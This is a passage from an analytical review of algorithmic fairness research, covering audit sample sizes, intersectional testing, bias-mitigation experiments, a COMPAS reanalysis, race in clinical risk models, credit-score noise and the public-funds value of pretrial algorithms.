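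The budget went up to 20,000 simulated days, or about 830 for each combination of policy and group. A real call centre would have to run each policy for more than two years to collect that many days of data per combination. Even at large budgets, dividing the days equally was less reliable than concentrating them on the closest comparisons. The usual mistakes were rejecting the best fair policy as unfair or picking a worse fair one. Allocating days to find the best performer without regard to fairness did poorly.

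The emergency department also had 12 policies, and 90 per cent of patients in one of its two groups needed help with communication. The researchers set the tolerance at 13 minutes for average waits, 28 for 90th percentiles and 38 for the longest tenth of waits, so that all three measures led to the same best policy and the same price of fairness. After 5,000 simulated days, their method had reached an 85 per cent chance of picking that policy using the average, but remained below 85 per cent using the other two measures, with a chance of about 80 per cent for the longest tenth.

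Simulated days are easy to generate, so a hospital with a good simulation might be able to use the stricter fairness measures. But simulating more days would not show whether the simulation misrepresents how long real patients take to treat. The hospital would have to check that against its own records.

### Small samples can shift the trade-off

Limited data also make it harder to build the model an agency has chosen. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) examine an agency that picks a point on the frontier and then must estimate the corresponding model from a sample. They assume a single linear model for two groups.

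For example, a model might have one adjustable setting that works best at 1 for group A and at 0 for group B. Each group's excess error is the squared distance from its own best setting. An agency that cares equally about both groups would choose 0.5, which gives each an excess error of 0.25. If sampling error leads it to choose 0.6 instead, A's excess error falls to 0.16 and B's rises to 0.36. The average rises by only 4 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.26, so an agency that monitored only the average would hardly notice the 44 per cent rise in B's excess error.

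Fallah and colleagues show that this happens more generally. Near the chosen point, small changes in the model mostly move errors from one group to the other, so the agency's weighted total changes little. In a simple version of their setup with large samples, each group has a nearly even chance of doing better than the agency intended while the other does worse.

The limit on how far actual errors can differ from intended ones, across the whole frontier, shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. A large sample from group A therefore can't make up for a small one from group B. Equal samples don't guarantee equal harm either, because the same mistake in the model raises errors more in a group whose characteristics vary more.

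How an agency should divide a sample between groups depends on what it already knows. If it knows how characteristics are distributed in each group but has few recorded outcomes, it should sample more from the group with the higher weight or the less predictable outcomes. If it must also estimate those distributions, the samples should be closer to equal in size the more the groups differ in how characteristics predict outcomes.

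### Intersecting groups

A model can treat women and ethnic minorities fairly on average but still make many errors about women from one minority. Checking for this takes more data because the groups are smaller and there are more of them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses COMPAS data with six ethnic categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations.

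Suppose an auditor compares one of these groups with each of the other 35 and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm. A standard correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. Detecting the difference between rates of 10 and 15 per cent then takes about 1,400 people per group instead of 680. Even if the auditor can sample every group directly, the audit needs about 51,000 people in total, compared with fewer than 1,400 for two groups.

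Real datasets can fall far short of this. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for clinical risk models, has 78 patient groups with a median of 308 patients in the test data. The smallest intersecting group, Black patients without insurance, has 30. In its simulations, the chance of detecting a five-point gap was 15 per cent with 1,000 patients per group, 73 per cent with 8,000 and 88 per cent with 12,000. None of the benchmark's groups has 8,000 patients. The chances are much lower than in the invented example, partly because the measure depends on patients who had the predicted outcome.

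Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a programme refuses 90 per cent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before a test at the 5 per cent level can show that it is disadvantaged. With 34 members, all of them would be refused by chance nearly 3 per cent of the time, which is more than the 2.5 per cent the test allows in each direction.

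Many audits ignore statistical uncertainty and report unfairness whenever a gap between groups exceeds a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data 20 times and applied a threshold of ten percentage points to gaps in selection rates. For one small group, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, but a test that accounted for group size consistently found too little evidence of unfairness. For a large group in census data, the test detected a gap that was below the threshold.

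A statistical test alone is a poor substitute for deciding how large a gap is acceptable. It can detect gaps too small to matter in a very large group, and it will miss serious harm in a very small one.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) defines fairness in a way that lets auditors ignore groups below a chosen share of the population. Ferrara and colleagues describe a related version that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, so a 30-point gap for 1 per cent of the population counts the same as a 0.6-point gap for half of it. This makes the audit manageable by giving the least protection to the smallest groups.

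### Choosing the measure, tolerance and budget together

Liu and colleagues conclude that an organisation should choose its fairness measure, its tolerance and its budget for evidence together. Suppose checking one case costs £20. In the example with error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, showing that the gap is above zero costs about £27,000, while showing that it exceeds 2.5 points costs about £109,000. An agency with £50,000 could check 1,250 people per group, enough to show that the gap exceeds a tolerance of up to about 1.3 points. If its rules set the tolerance at 2.5 points, it couldn't reliably enforce them on that budget, and it should know this before the audit.

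An organization that can't collect enough data to verify fairness within its budget could raise the budget, widen the tolerance or use a measure that needs less data. Changing the measure is reasonable only if the new one still covers the harm in question. A hospital worried about patients who wait six hours gains little from proving that average waits are equal. It would do better to keep measuring the longest tenth of waits and either pay for more data or accept a wider tolerance.

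For groups too small to test on any affordable budget, the agency can still publish the range of gaps consistent with its data. Ferrara and colleagues provide a method for calculating this range in small groups. The public would learn much more from a range of 5 points in a group's favour to 25 points against it than from a statement that the audit found no significant unfairness.

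## Experiments on the effects and costs of bias mitigation

Researchers usually test a mitigation method by training a model on a public dataset with and without it, then comparing the fairness gap and performance of the two versions. In *Fairness on a budget, across the board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) did this with 5,940 training runs. They tested eight ordinary engineering steps, such as rescaling the inputs, because many developers avoid specialised fairness software.

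The experiments used five datasets: COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (which Americans earn more than $50,000), German Credit (loan risk), and two others covering a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns and violent crime in American communities. The researchers trained up to six kinds of model on each dataset and measured gaps by sex, race, age or marital status. They ran every combination 20 times and compared the results with 20 runs of the same model without the mitigation step.

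### A cost-effectiveness ratio without money

Parziale and colleagues summarised each result in a cost-effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (performance without the step − performance with it) ÷ (gap with the step − gap without it)

The "cost" is lost model performance, such as lower accuracy. It excludes wages, computing bills and payments for data, so an agency can't use the ratio to choose between mitigation and buying more records.

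The researchers consider a ratio between −1 and 1 balanced, and a ratio near zero ideal. But opposite results can produce the same ratio. Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 84 per cent and a gap of 30 points.

| Result of the step | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer and more accurate | 86% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Fairer but less accurate | 82% | 20 | −0.2 |
| Less fair but more accurate | 86% | 40 | −0.2 |
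| Less fair and less accurate | 82% | 40 | 0.2 |

The best and worst results both have a ratio of 0.2. Parziale and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate changes in fairness and performance as well as the ratio, but they interpret the ratio inconsistently. In their method section, they treat values above 1 as fairness gained at a disproportionate loss of performance, but in their results section they describe 4.3 as an improvement in both.

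The ratio also becomes very large in magnitude when fairness hardly changes. If accuracy falls by one point and the gap narrows by a hundredth of a point, the ratio is −100. This may explain some of the extreme results, such as −159 for one model trained on the Adult data. Each published figure is an average over several measures of fairness and performance, so one tiny change in fairness can dominate it.

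The table below shows how many of the published ratios were within the researchers' own balanced range. The effort ratings come from an earlier survey of practitioners that the researchers cite.

| Step | What it does | Effort | Ratios from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Alters the input data, for example by adding random noise | Low | 22 of 24 |
| Min-max scaling | Puts all inputs on the same scale | Low | 22 of 27 |
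| Oversampling | Duplicates records of the rarer outcome | Low | 9 of 15 |
| Regularisation | Penalises differences in predictions | High | 6 of 14 |
| Undersampling | Removes records of the commoner outcome | Low | 5 of 15 |
| Simple imputation | Fills in missing values with an average or the commonest value | Medium to high | 1 of 3 |
| Iterative imputation | Estimates missing values from the other inputs | Medium to high | 1 of 4 |
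| Feature selection | Keeps only the most relevant inputs | Medium to high | 3 of 13 |

Parziale and colleagues single out feature selection and min-max scaling as generally reliable. The count of balanced ratios supports them on scaling, but feature selection had the smallest share. The evidence is stronger for mutation testing, which also narrowed gaps most consistently on the COMPAS, German Credit and crime data. One reason for caution is that mutation testing can involve adding noise, and adding noise also reduced the loss from fairness in Goethals and colleagues' tests.

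Scaling did best at clustering, or sorting people into groups with similar characteristics. It stops inputs with large numbers, such as income in dollars, from dominating the measure of similarity. This result is useful to a bank dividing its customers into market segments, but less relevant to decisions to approve or refuse people.

The rankings depend heavily on the design of the experiment. The same team's preliminary study, *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025), used the same five datasets but only one kind of model and one sensitive attribute per dataset, for a total of 45 experiments. In that study, both kinds of imputation and oversampling balanced fairness and performance well, while mutation testing was less effective. An agency that relied on the preliminary study would have chosen some of the steps that did worst in the later one.

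### Which groups gain and which lose

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured outcomes separately for the group that the original models favoured ("privileged") and the other group ("unprivileged"), because average accuracy does not show who bears the loss. The study tested eight specialised mitigation methods, including reweighting, which Amsterdam also tried on its welfare model. It applied each method to 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute, built from five datasets and four kinds of model, for a total of 256 combinations of method and task.

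In each task, one prediction counts as favourable, such as good credit or no reoffending. The selection rate is the share of people who receive that prediction. The true positive rate is the same share among only the people whose recorded outcome was favourable. The table shows averages across the 32 tasks for four of the methods.

| Method | Selection rate, privileged / unprivileged | True positive rate, privileged / unprivileged |
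|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% / 34.8% | 70.4% / 60.5% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% / 38.5% | 64.6% / 66.1% |
| Adjusting predictions to equalise error rates | 46.5% / 39.2% | 66.0% / 63.1% |
| Adding synthetic records and removing biased labels (FairSMOTE) | 46.2% / 39.7% | 66.9% / 68.7% |
| Training the model to ignore group membership (adversarial debiasing) | 46.2% / 35.4% | 65.4% / 64.9% |

All four methods narrowed the gap by lowering the privileged group's selection rate and raising the other group's. Adversarial debiasing mostly did the former, lowering the privileged group's rate by 2.7 points and raising the other's by only 0.6. Reweighting and FairSMOTE slightly reversed the average gap in true positive rates.

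Across all eight methods, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64 per cent of the 256 pairings and fell in 3 per cent. The privileged group's rate fell in 52 per cent and rose in 7 per cent. Larger improvements in fairness tended to go with larger gains for the unprivileged group and larger losses for the privileged group.

Chen and colleagues overstate this pattern by calling it zero-sum. The counts for the two groups are separate, so they show only that one group gained while the other lost in somewhere between 41 and 133 of the 256 pairings. The total number of favourable predictions was not fixed either. MirrorFair, the method they consider the best available, raised the overall selection rate by an average of 2.3 points.

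Some of the favourable predictions that the privileged group lost had been mistakes. With reweighting, the share of its undeserving members who got a favourable prediction fell from 33 to 29 per cent. A lender would welcome that change, but reweighting also led to the rejection of more good applicants from that group.

The results are still more encouraging than those for images and text, where earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found levelling down. One proposed explanation is that large image models can meet a fairness constraint almost perfectly on their training data but fail to meet it on new data. The models in the 32 tasks made errors on an average of 9 per cent of their training data, and each group's gains and losses on new data were similar to those on the training data.

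The pattern was less clear when the researchers combined two attributes, such as sex and race, to make four groups. The least favoured group's selection rate rose in 68 per cent of pairings, and the most favoured group's fell in 49 per cent. For the second most favoured group, which might be White women or Black men, for example, the rate rose in 23 of the 84 pairings and fell in 25.

### Helping one group without taking from the other

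Chen and colleagues also tried applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to both groups, this raised the privileged group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks. The unprivileged group's rate stayed the same in 31, and overall accuracy did not change significantly in 28.

By the usual measures, the selective version was less fair. The gap in selection rates was significantly larger than with the full version in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. Yet the unprivileged group did just as well and the privileged group did better. A policy maker would prefer the selective version for improving people's outcomes and the full version for equalizing selection rates.

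The selective version avoids taking favourable predictions away from the privileged group by giving out more of them overall. It raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the full version. For 10,000 loan applicants, that is 330 extra approvals instead of 230. Chen and colleagues regard the difference as marginal, and add that rating more defendants as unlikely to reoffend takes no extra social resources. Both claims are debatable. Someone has to fund the 330 extra loans, and if some of the additional defendants rated low-risk reoffend, their victims are harmed. The approach may also be unlawful, as may separate thresholds for each group.

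Fully equalizing selection rates can reduce accuracy when nobody may lose a favorable prediction. In a cruder approach than MirrorFair, the researchers kept the privileged group's predictions and lowered the threshold for the other group until both had the same selection rate. Accuracy was significantly lower than with MirrorFair in 24 of 32 tasks. The gap in selection rates was smaller in 19 tasks, but the gap in true positive rates was larger in 21, so which method was fairer depended on the measure.

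Many public programmes have a fixed number of places and can't use either approach. Rodolfa and others (2020) examined four such policy settings, in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the models' selections after training and found that fairness improved substantially with very little loss of accuracy. This fits Goethals and colleagues' later account, in which swapping people with similar predicted needs reduces accuracy only slightly.

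### COMPAS reanalysed

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that estimates like Corbett-Davies and colleagues' 9 per cent rise in violent crime exaggerate the harm from making algorithms fairer, because arrest records are racially biased.

They began with 60,789 COMPAS risk scores and asked whether Black people got higher scores than otherwise similar people. To make the two groups comparable, they used three techniques:

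- Weighting counts some people for more than others, so that the groups have the same mix of characteristics such as age.
- Matching pairs each Black person with a similar person from another group and drops people who have no good match.
- A causal forest repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares scores by race within each set.

By these estimates, Black people's scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher than those of similar people. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict who would get a high score. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, but 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. Yes-or-no predictions can easily exaggerate a difference. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another have high scores, and a model uses only each person's group, it is most accurate when it predicts a high score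 for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

The researchers then trained a series of models that gave increasing weight to equal selection rates. In the fairest model, accuracy fell from 76 to 53 per cent for Black people and from 82 to 78 per cent for others. The researchers measured accuracy against COMPAS's own scores, which they consider biased, so these figures partly reflect how far the new model departed from those scores.

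They therefore also checked the predictions against records of who reoffended within two years, which in practice means who was rearrested. The table totals their results for all 1,244 people in the test. The two unconstrained models differ, so each constrained model should be compared with the unconstrained model to its left.

| | No constraint | Equal selection rates | No constraint | Equalised odds |
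|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Rated high risk but not rearrested | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Rated low risk but rearrested | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

The constrained model equalised selection rates by rating almost everybody low risk. Rating everybody low risk would have been 64.5 per cent accurate, so the model was almost useless as a guide to risk. The experiment is a poor test of what is lost by equalising selection rates, because the number of people rated high risk also fell by more than nine-tenths. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the detention rate at 30 per cent throughout.

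The equalised-odds model was only 0.6 percentage points less accurate than its unconstrained counterpart. It wrongly rated 102 fewer people as high risk but failed to identify 110 more people who were rearrested. If judges followed the ratings, the change would be worthwhile as long as wrongly rating someone high risk did at least 1.08 times as much harm as missing a future rearrest.

The results also fell far short of equalised odds. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27 to 8 per cent for Black people and from 10 to 3 per cent for others. Black people in this group were still nearly three times as likely as others to be wrongly rated high risk.

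### How much depends on biased arrests

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that fairness constraints can make a model worse at predicting rearrest. They argue, however, that courts want to predict crime, and that police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct. According to one source they cite, Black people made up 29 per cent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. They reason that a constraint does not reduce public safety if it lowers Black people's predicted risk by no more than the arrest records inflate it.

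The argument is valid, but its importance depends on the size of the inflation, which the study doesn't measure. In the test data, 42 per cent of Black people and 29 per cent of others were rearrested. For the true rates to be equal at 29 per cent, about a third of the Black group's rearrests would have to result from heavier policing or mistaken arrests. Undetected offences by people in the other group could also account for part of the difference.

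The estimate of 12 to 19 per cent can't establish whether biased arrests cause the gap, because it compares the risk scores of similar people, not arrests with offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that it is close to an 11 per cent racial gap that another study found in pretrial detention. They call this similarity a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, that biased arrests are the cause, but two gaps of similar size can have different causes.

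The causal estimate also has a weakness, because weighting, matching and causal forests can adjust only for recorded characteristics. The article says that the comparison controls for criminal history, but its appendix lists no variable for the number of previous arrests or convictions. If Black people in the data had more previous arrests, part of the 12 to 19 per cent could reflect that difference. Those arrests may have been biased, but that is a different claim from saying that COMPAS scored people with the same record differently.

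Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied violent crime, for which they thought arrest data were less biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this, citing research that found no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after accounting for neighbourhood and economic conditions. Their own test covers all reoffending, so it does not directly check the 9 per cent estimate.

Bias against Black people also can't explain the whole loss under equal selection rates, because 47 of the 190 additional rearrested people whom that model missed were not Black. The result under equalised odds is better evidence for the article's conclusion, since accuracy barely fell even when measured against the disputed arrest records.

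Cofone and Khern-am-nuai add that most prediction problems have several equally accurate models, some of which discriminate less than others. An agency whose model falls short of the fairness-accuracy frontier may therefore only need to look for a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate.

### The same method applied to mortgages

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compare their results with a 2023 study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which used American mortgage applications from 2019. A model trained on lenders' past decisions approved Black applicants less often than white and other applicants. Mitigation reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

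| | Before mitigation | After mitigation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 | +7,772 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 | +9,068 |

Both groups gained because total approvals rose by 11 per cent. Black applicants received fewer of the extra approvals than other applicants did. As with the selective use of MirrorFair, the model avoided a conflict between groups by approving more people, which a lender with limited funds may not be able to do. The average loan was also 36 per cent smaller.

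Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants, while the false positive rate rose by 362 per cent. The model had learned from past approvals and refusals, not from repayments, so a false positive was an applicant whom the model approved but a lender had turned down, and who might have repaid in full. The study therefore can't show whether the extra loans would have lost money, which would require default records.

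### Computing, energy and staff time

Neither Parziale and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report running times, energy use or staff hours in their comparisons. The amount of computing depends largely on when engineers intervene. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods applied during training can require a lot of computing and are harder to fit into an existing system. Adjusting a trained model's predictions avoids retraining it.

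The designs of some methods give a rough idea of how much extra computing they need. MirrorFair trains two models, one on the original data and another on a copy that represents how people's records might look if they belonged to a different group. The search for a fairer COMPAS model produced at least 30 candidates. Training 30 candidates would cost £60 at £2 each, far less than an engineer's wages, but £600,000 at £20,000 each. The cost of computing is therefore unlikely to decide whether mitigation is worthwhile for the small tables of data in these experiments, but it could matter for very large models.

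De Martino and others have compared mitigation algorithms on fairness, environmental sustainability and economic sustainability. Parziale and colleagues summarise the result as complex trade-offs, particularly between fairness and performance. An agency can estimate the cost to its own budget by comparing the electricity or cloud computing bills for training its model with and without mitigation.

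Staff time is harder to predict. The practitioners rated rescaling inputs as taking little effort and regularisation as taking a lot, but a rating of "high" could mean three days or three months. The ratings also exclude the work of finding out why a gap exists, getting legal advice and checking the new model.

### The limits of public datasets

The experiments by Parziale and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues share much of their data, including COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and the Portuguese bank's records, so their results do not independently confirm each other. The data are also old. COMPAS dates from 2013 and 2014, the bank's campaigns began in 2008, and the Adult data come from the 1994 census. A method that narrows a gap between groups in these records might do little for a benefits agency with different forms, claimants and causes of error.

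Chen and colleagues randomly divided each dataset into training and test data 20 times, so every run used the same people. For German Credit, which has only 1,000 people, a statistically significant result shows that a method had a consistent effect on those records, but it is much weaker evidence about the next 1,000 applicants. An agency should test two or three promising methods on its own recent cases and set aside some data that it doesn't use to choose between them.

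None of the experiments tested what happened when officials used the fairer predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia, who received risk scores but did not always follow them. Defendants under 23 received sentences almost 30 per cent shorter than those of older defendants at the same risk level. Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same score, a difference that a fairer score alone would not have removed.

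## Estimates of fairness gains in money and health

A fairer prediction helps people only if it changes a decision. To value the gain, researchers must estimate how many decisions change and what each change is worth to the person affected.

### What a better diabetes score is worth

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) estimates the monetary cost of the problem in the earlier diabetes example, where a model that ignores ethnicity causes some Asian patients to miss a worthwhile test. It compares a model based on age and body mass index with one that also uses race and ethnicity.

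The simpler model was badly calibrated. About 2 per cent of the Asian patients it gave a 1 per cent risk had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5 per cent of the white patients it gave a 2 per cent risk. Adding ten more facts, including family history, waist size and income, did not solve the problem.

The valuation has four steps:

1. Screening one person costs 1 unit, which covers the test and the patient's time. The researchers suggest a value of $100.
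2. Detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 units, or $7,000. They chose 70 because it makes screening worthwhile above a risk of 1/70, close to the 1.5 per cent threshold in medical guidelines. They did not measure the benefit directly.
3. Screening someone is therefore worth their true risk times $7,000, minus $100. An Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk gains $40 on average, and a white patient with a 1.2 per cent risk loses $16.
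4. The gain from using race is the average value of the decisions made with it, minus the average value of those made without it.

The last column below divides the average gain by the share of people whose recommendation changes.

| Group | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person | Gain per changed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 | $49 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | $23 |
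| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | About $1 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | About $1 |

White patients gain mainly by avoiding unnecessary tests. The simpler model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients, but this rarely affected whether it recommended a test. A patient whose true risk is 10 per cent still gets the test if the model estimates 6 per cent. If the true risk is 1.6 per cent and the estimate is 1.3 per cent, the patient misses the test but loses only $12 on average. A large calibration error may do little harm because decisions change only for people near the threshold, who have little to gain or lose.

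The average gain was about $1.50 per patient, or $1.5 million for a health system with a million patients. The system might already hold the ethnicity records it needs. But a small loss of trust could cancel the gain. If the use of race led one patient in 400 to skip screening, and those patients had a 10 per cent risk of diabetes, each would lose $600 on average, which is $1.50 when spread across all patients. Coots and colleagues accept that such concerns may justify leaving race out.

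The estimates assume that detecting diabetes is worth the same at any age and in any group. If early treatment helped one group more than others, using race would probably be worth more.

### Other diseases and scarce treatment

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, the same team (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to three other diseases. They set the benefit of treating or screening someone who has the disease, or would develop it, at 1 unit, so the cost of intervening equals the risk threshold.

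| Decision | Risk threshold | Same recommendation with and without race | Benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

An extra benefit of 2.0 is equivalent to treating two more people per 10,000 who need it, at no cost. The gain for diabetes is about 2.1. No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

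The researchers averaged the scores that the existing models would give a person under each racial category, instead of training new models without race. They assumed that the original scores were accurate. A model trained without race might perform better than these averages. They also warn that if a racial difference in recorded disease comes from unequal diagnosis, a form of label bias, using race could make predictions worse.

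The gains are much larger when treatment is scarce, because the threshold then depends on capacity. If there were only enough diabetes tests for the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would be about 6 per cent. Testing someone with a 4 per cent risk instead of someone with an 8 per cent risk would then lose $280 on average. In the statin example, if only people with a risk above 12 per cent could have the drugs, Black patients would get 533 units per 10,000 patients without the use of race and about 80 more with it. A policy maker should find out whether a threshold marks the point where treatment stops being worthwhile or where the money runs out.

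THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction* recommends measuring the clinical value a model gives each group. It warns that fairness methods often lead to levelling down, where gaps between groups shrink because the model performs worse for some of them.

### The argument over race in clinical prediction

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that removing race from risk scores would harm patients of all races. A doctor who knows a patient's race as well as their age and blood pressure can still ignore race, so the extra information cannot make the best available decision worse. It improves the decision whenever the best treatment differs by race among patients who are otherwise alike.

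Critics reply that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that doctors should use it only if there is a plausible causal reason. Manski answers that prediction requires only a statistical association. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to predict risk without knowing whether the link comes from shared genes, a shared environment or both.

Manski responds to the objection that using race perpetuates inequality by arguing that doctors who do their best for each patient are treating patients fairly. This assumes that medical tools serve each patient's interests, but much of the critics' concern is that they may not always do so. Older lung-function equations used different reference values for different races. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites an estimate that replacing them with a single standard improved the early diagnosis of respiratory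 disease in Black people. Manski agrees that an algorithm can have the wrong target, but sees that as a reason to change the target.

Some patients may also find the use of race offensive. Manski knows of no research on how many do, or on how many would accept it in return for better health. He thinks those who want to remove race should show that the social benefit exceeds the harm to care. In the diabetes estimates, the harm to Black and Hispanic patients was equivalent to about five cents per person, so this is easier to show in some cases than his argument suggests.

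His argument also assumes that doctors know the true risk in each group. In practice they rely on estimates, and *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) shows that adding race to a risk model does not always help. At a 5 per cent risk threshold, adding race increased the benefit for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but the model without race worked better for white and Black patients.

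Including race in an algorithm can also compensate for poor data. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines an algorithm that uses family history, which the records often understate for Black patients. When the algorithm included race, 74.4 per cent of the people in the higher-risk half were Black, compared with 66.1 per cent when it did not. Better family histories might reduce the need to include race, but an agency would have to pay to collect them.

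Even an accurate model can lead to less care for people because they are disadvantaged. Lung cancer screening adds fewer days of life, on average, for people likely to die early of something else. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* (2023) reports that some African Americans narrowly miss eligibility for this reason, with an average expected gain of 15.5 days against a threshold of 16.2. The researchers propose using race to predict lung cancer deaths, but not letting a group's shorter life expectancy disqualify its members. This rule would not maximise days of life, but someone who thought the shorter life expectancy unjust might still accept it.

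The purpose of the prediction matters too. Healthcare Economist summarises work by Basu on algorithms used to reward healthcare providers for good outcomes. If such an algorithm predicts worse outcomes for one race, providers may not be penalised for making less effort for those patients.

### How thin credit files affect mortgage approvals

In medicine, researchers could improve a score by adding group membership. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that this hardly helps in American credit scoring, where the main problem is a lack of information about individuals. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to data on their mortgages, income and ethnicity.

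In predicting which mortgage applicants would default, a widely used credit score was 7 per cent worse for minorities than for non-minorities, and 9 per cent worse for low-income applicants than for richer ones. Training a separate model for each group, or giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training, made little difference. About half of the gap in predictive power came from visible features of the credit files, such as few past loans or a short credit history.

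A noisy score can lead a lender to refuse a good borrower. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose expected default rate is below 6 per cent, and members of one group default 8 per cent of the time on average. One applicant's score suggests a rate of 4 per cent. If the score is precise and the lender gives it 80 per cent of the weight and the group average 20 per cent, the expected rate is 4.8 per cent and the applicant gets the loan. If the score is noisier and the lender gives it only 40 per cent of the weight, the expected rate is 6.4 per cent and the lender refuses.

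To estimate how often this happens, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the rejected applicants were. They used the fact that banks lend more freely just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages lending in poorer areas. The extra loans show how often people close to the approval threshold repay. Among these borrowers, 6.9 per cent of minorities and 6.3 per cent of non-minorities defaulted, so there was no clear sign that lenders set a stricter standard for minorities.

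Blattner and Nelson then built a model of lending in which the error in minority applicants' scores was typically 2.2 times as large as in others'. Lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and over 50 per cent of the others. Making the scores equally precise raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

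Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also identified applicants whom lenders should have refused. This estimate is less reliable because the examinations had a weaker measured effect on lending to this group.

The model leaves the applicants' actual default risk unchanged, so it isolates the effect of better information. It does not include the cost of obtaining that information, and perfectly precise data may not be available to buy. If an agency could achieve equal precision by spending $50 on each applicant's file, it would pay about $625 per additional minority approval and $6,250 per additional low-income approval. The agency could use these figures to choose between better data and other ways of widening access, such as loan guarantees.

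### The marginal value of public funds

The marginal value of public funds compares the benefit of a policy to the people it affects with its net cost to government:

MVPF = benefit to people ÷ (upfront cost − savings to government)

Economists usually measure a policy's benefit by how much people would be willing to pay for it. A marginal value of public funds (MVPF) of 2 means that each dollar of net public spending provides $2 of benefit. If the policy saves the government more than its upfront cost, economists call the MVPF infinite, because the policy helps people at no net cost to the government.

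Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated an infinite marginal value of public funds (MVPF) for all four algorithms they examined. Their most detailed example is a tool that helps New York City judges decide who should await trial in jail.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People detained each year without the new tool | 20,000 cases × 50% | 10,000 |
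| Detentions avoided | A quarter of the 40% reduction possible if judges always followed the algorithm | 1,000 |
| Benefit to the people released | 1,000 × $3,200 for freedom and higher earnings | $3.2 million |
| Savings to the city | 1,000 × 115 days × $1,500 a day × 20% | $34.5 million |
| Cost of building and introducing the tool | Reported cost of $2.7 million, increased by about half | $4 million |

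The 40 per cent reduction comes from a simulation with no increase in crime or missed court dates. Most of the calculated benefit is the city's saving, which is uncertain. Ludwig and colleagues assume that releasing one person saves 20 per cent of the average cost of detention, but they note that staffing at the Rikers Island jail hardly changed as its population fell. If the city saved nothing, the MVPF would be 0.8 for the first year and, ignoring maintenance costs, 3.2 over four years of use.

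The formula has no separate term for fairness, so the calculated MVPF would be the same if all 1,000 people released were white. But Ludwig and colleagues point out that Black people make up 57 per cent of jail inmates and Hispanic people 32 per cent, so the benefits would go mostly to disadvantaged groups. They also report that the city's previous tool recommended release for 31.7 per cent of Black defendants and 41.1 per cent of white defendants, while the new tool recommends it for 83.9 and 83.5 per cent respectively.

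Willingness to pay can also undervalue benefits to poor people. The estimate includes $2,200 for avoiding 115 days in jail, or about $19 a day, based on how much defendants would pay for their freedom. Many defendants have little money, so the figure is weak evidence of how much freedom matters to them. Distributional weights could partly correct for this.

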